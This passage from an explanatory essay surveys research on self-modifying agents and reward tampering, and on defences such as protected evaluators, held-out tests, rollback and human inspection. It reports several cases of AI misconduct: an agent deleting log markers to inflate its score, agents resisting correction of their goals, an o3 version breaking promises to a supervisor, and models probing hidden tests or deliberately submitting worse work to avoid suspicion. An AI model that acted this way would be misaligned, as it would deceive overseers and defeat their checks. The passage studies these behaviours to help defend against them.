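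Selecting by score would have favored the agent that removed the markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code because such cases were more frequent when agents could see it, though they do not say by how much. The agent could still alter the log, because its own program produced it. The experiment was a single run, so it cannot show how often a search like this finds a trick before a real solution.

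### Three ways to value a changed future

H59 and the agent that removed the markers both emerged from trial and selection, but an agent that plans ahead might alter its evaluation deliberately. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would do so. At each step, the agent in the paper chooses an ordinary action and can also choose its next *utility function*, which rates what has happened so far on a scale from 0 to 1.

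Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened up to step $k$ apart from self-modifications. The agent can value the future in three ways:

$$V^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$V^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$V^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t,\pi_{t+1},\dots}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

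The subscript of 𝔼 is the policy that the agent expects to follow. A *hedonistic* agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its current policy π even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but foresees that modifying itself will change how it acts.

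Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that ten games remain and each win is worth 1. The program predicts that it will win six games if it keeps its utility function and one if it replaces it.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
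|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy keeps its goals. It may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but each later policy serves the original utility function equally well in the situations the agent actually reaches. It would not adopt a worse policy, because that would lower the value it expects now.

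The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the evidence that the utility function uses. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report high rewards without any wins. In reinforcement learning, the utility is the latest reward, so a false reward counts as much as an earned one. H59 and the agent that removed the markers both falsified evidence, and foresight about self-modification would not have ruled out either case. A utility function that also depends on the agent's actions can help, but a person has to specify it correctly.

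Stable goals are a disadvantage if they are wrong, because a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. It may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. An agent that selects learning strategies could therefore stop trying new ones too early.

### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent keeps its goals only if it always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short of this. At the start, such an agent's expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. After $t$ steps, self-modification may have cost it up to

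$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of the value it could still obtain from then on. This happens because a loss of δ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent looks ahead from the start. A self-modification that will ruin the agent much later can therefore look like a tiny mistake now. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

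If an agent instead has mistaken knowledge, and always makes the best choice by a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at any time. The table compares the two limits when ε is 0.01, γ is 0.9 and the highest possible value is 10.

| Step | Limit on loss from imperfect choices | Limit on loss from a slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
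| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 67 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

An agent also has a limit that does not grow with time if its beliefs about its environment are somewhat inaccurate or its discount factor is too low. Such an agent still protects its almost correct goals, whereas an agent that chooses imperfectly may give up its goals.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this far. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that self-modification has no direct effect on the environment, that the agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes it, and that nobody can correct the agent. They also assume a fixed limit on the size of its errors, whereas a real agent might make mostly small errors and a few large ones. The growing loss matters only to people who discount the future less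 than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues think this is likely, since designers often introduce discounting to make planning easier.

### Models that follow their grader

A language model can learn in training to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, without altering any code or records. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can hack a reward out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests.

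When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intentions behave in the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader prefers one option and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
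2. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses the first option.

If the first copy chooses that option in 70% of runs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points. The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users', because a model that learns only the grader's may infer that users share them. Stating the preferences in the prompt is less reliable, since a capable model may recognise the test and act accordingly.

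The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests the method on three models, each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target. Another model, trained to hack rewards, had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The first options were about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the trend is probably not just due to later versions learning the documents better.

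In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what the documents had taught it about the grader. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
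|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it expected the grader to reward honesty. It could therefore score well on an ordinary honesty test, but that score would be weak evidence of how it would behave under a different grader.

The documents may have changed more than the belief they were meant to change. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The trend on coding style also varied from test to test, and it comes from successive versions of one model. None of these models was choosing its own learning strategies. In a model that did, reward-seeking could lead it to favour strategies it expects the evaluator to approve over those that would help it learn.

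### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A protected evaluator prevents an agent from rewriting the rule used to evaluate it. EURISKO's meta-level provided this protection, and the success-story algorithm's rule for comparing reward rates is also protected. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring systems with a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

The missing markers show that the evaluator's records need protection too. The program that runs the tools could keep its own list of tool calls that the agent can't change, so the agent would gain nothing by removing the markers. In EURISKO, protected code could have recorded which heuristic was running when each conjecture appeared.

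Protection can also block useful changes. The agent that scored 1.67 succeeded partly because its ancestors had improved the logging, which a locked log would have prevented. Separate logs for the agent and the evaluator would avoid this conflict. Neither log would help against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model leaves the evaluator intact and adapts to it.

### Testing on unfamiliar tasks

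Held-out evaluation can show whether a gain depends on one particular test. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, which was not used to develop it. That was twice the starting agent's score and close to the score of the best agent developed on Polyglot. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench could not have produced this gain. The best agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. Such a small gain is not evidence of cheating, because the two benchmarks call for different tools.

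A second score that the agent never sees can serve a similar purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In a world about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose reliably, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

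A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a world designed to test whether an agent accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and moved onto it.

Some agents also try to find out what hidden tests contain. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR, in which the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

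### Undoing changes

Undoing a change limits the damage only after something has identified the change as bad. The success-story algorithm uses recorded reward to decide which changes to keep, so it would keep a change that falsely raised the recorded reward. If the agent can postpone its evaluation, a harmful change may last longer, and if the agent earns reward for progress, it may even gain reward by relearning what the algorithm undid. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets people return to an agent from before the markers disappeared, but they would also have to discard any descendants that inherited the change.

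The analysis by Tětek and colleagues gives a reason to keep the original policy available. As long as that policy is still within ε of optimal in the agent's current situation, returning to it lowers expected value by at most ε and may raise it by far more. But a realistic agent would resist returning to it if doing so also changed its utility function.

One of EURISKO's heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This could have been destructive, but by luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

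### Human inspection

People discovered both H59 and the missing markers. Lenat studied H59 because it looked too good, and Sakana AI credits the archive's record of every change for the quick discovery of the missing markers. Such supervision can take a lot of work. While EURISKO was designing fleets, Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament win.

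The two tricks also produced suspiciously high scores, at or near the maximum. A more capable model may avoid such scores. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits known biases in its graders and conceals that it does so, to help researchers test their inspection methods.

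Reading a model's reasoning helps detect reward-seeking only if the reasoning mentions the grader. In tests designed to provoke this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but their final actions targeted it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against such behaviour, once found, may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.
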